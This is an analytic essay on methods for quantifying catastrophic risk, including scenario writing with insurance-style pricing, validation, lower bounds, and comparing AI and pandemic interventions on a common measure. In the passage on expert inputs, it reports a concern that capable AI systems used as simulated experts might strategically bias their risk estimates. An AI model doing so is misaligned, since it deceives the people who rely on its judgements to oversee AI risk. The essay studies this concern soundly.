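Fault trees and attack models leave out any catastrophe that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a process to narrow this gap. They divide catastrophic events into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One group would keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios, moving events out of the unimagined category. Independent insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each scenario was and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat.

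The American terrorism insurance programme offers a partial precedent. It has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the bomb, the wind and the time of day all specified. Those insurers had to estimate only their losses, whereas the underwriters Carpenter and colleagues describe would also have to estimate the probability. That is much harder and makes less sense for so specific an event, so a useful price would have to cover a whole class of similar attacks.

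The case for the proposal rests on a formal model and not on a trial. The model starts from a standard one in insurance, in which catastrophes arrive at random and each causes a random loss:

total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Carpenter and colleagues extend this and show that, under certain assumptions about the cost of writing and pricing scenarios, their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. The comparison is a fairly easy one to win, since a method that counts only past events gives no weight to anything unprecedented.

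Scenarios can make an estimate worse if underwriters overprice them. Suppose, for example, that the true expected loss is $10 billion a year: $1 billion from kinds of event that have happened, $5 billion from imagined ones and $4 billion from unimagined ones. An estimate based on history alone would be $1 billion. Underwriters who priced the imagined events accurately would raise it to $6 billion, and more good scenarios would bring it closer to $10 billion. But if vivid stories led them to price the imagined events five times too high, the estimate would be $26 billion, which is further from the true figure than the estimate from history alone.

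Keeping the two groups independent means that nobody prices their own story. But the underwriters still read the details, so they could overestimate the probability of a vivid story, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did. A second group of underwriters could price the broad class of event without seeing the story, and a large gap between the two prices would be a sign of this error. Carpenter and colleagues also want the stories to describe what might have reduced the damage. If underwriters priced each story twice, with P in place and without it, the difference would be an estimate of P's benefit.

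### Validation, coverage and experts

Jackson and colleagues complain that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and therefore difficult to use for ranking mitigations. Several of them helped build the quantitative models described above, so their preference for more quantitative work is unsurprising, but they openly acknowledge its limitations.

The workshop's participants thought validation was among the least developed parts of the field. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a whole risk model against, they suggested testing its parts. A randomized trial can measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers with one step of an attack, and analysts can compare the result with the tree's estimate for that step. Analysts can also vary the inputs to see whether the most important factors stay the same. The trial is the stronger check, because those factors can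 stay the same even when the risk model is wrong.

A separate problem is that any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, so participants suggested reading many current estimates as lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds good enough for comparing mitigations, which seems reasonable when the mitigations address the same modelled scenarios. But lower bounds can be badly misleading when comparing different catastrophes. Suppose analysts estimate expected damage at $2 billion a year from AI and $4 billion from pandemics. If the AI scenarios cover a fifth of the true AI risk and the pandemic scenarios cover four fifths of the true pandemic risk, the true figures are $10 billion for AI and $5 billion for pandemics, which reverses the ranking.

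The inputs depend on people who understand both AI and a second field, such as biology, and few people do. Murray and colleagues found that a single model could take experts up to a month of part-time work. Participants discussed using skilled general forecasters or simulated experts instead. Forecasters may lack the technical knowledge. Simulated experts are cheap, but using them would mean relying on an AI system to help judge how dangerous AI systems are, and Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems might bias their answers strategically.

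Their preferred response is to build several models with different structures. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of interventions, with A above B and B above C. A funder choosing a grant could act on that shared ranking if the models' probabilities didn't come from the same few experts.

### A common measure for different catastrophes

None of these works compares interventions against different catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues argue that quantitative models would make it possible to measure risks in different fields on the same scale, but the models so far cover only AI, and SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks. Denkenberger and colleagues' earlier comparison of resilient foods with AGI safety comes closest, because it linked both interventions to the same outcome, the long-term future.

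To compare P with Q, analysts would have to choose such an outcome, and the choice can decide the result. In the first example, P saved 10,000 lives in expectation over twenty years and Q saved 20,000, or 500 and 1,000 lives a year. Suppose P also prevents $1 billion of economic damage a year and Q prevents $100 million. P is then far better on SaferAI's measure, annual economic damage, but Q prevents more deaths. If we convert lives into money, Q comes out ahead whenever a life is worth more than $1.8 million, and it is well ahead at the $10 million or so that American agencies use. A funder who cared only about events that kill more than a tenth of humanity would need a third measure, the change in the probability of such an event.

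The models would also have to cover the same period and make the same assumptions about what governments already do, unlike the British planners' two disease scenarios.

Some catastrophes belong in both an AI model and a pandemic model. Suppose terrorists using AI to design a pathogen would cause 10,000 deaths a year in expectation. Intervention P would stop half of the attacks by cutting off the attackers' access to AI, and intervention Q would halve the deaths from any attack that went ahead. P would save 5,000 lives a year in the AI model, and Q would save 5,000 in the pandemic model. Adding these figures suggests that funding both would prevent all the deaths. In a joint model, Q can only help with the attacks that P fails to stop, so the two together save 7,500 lives.
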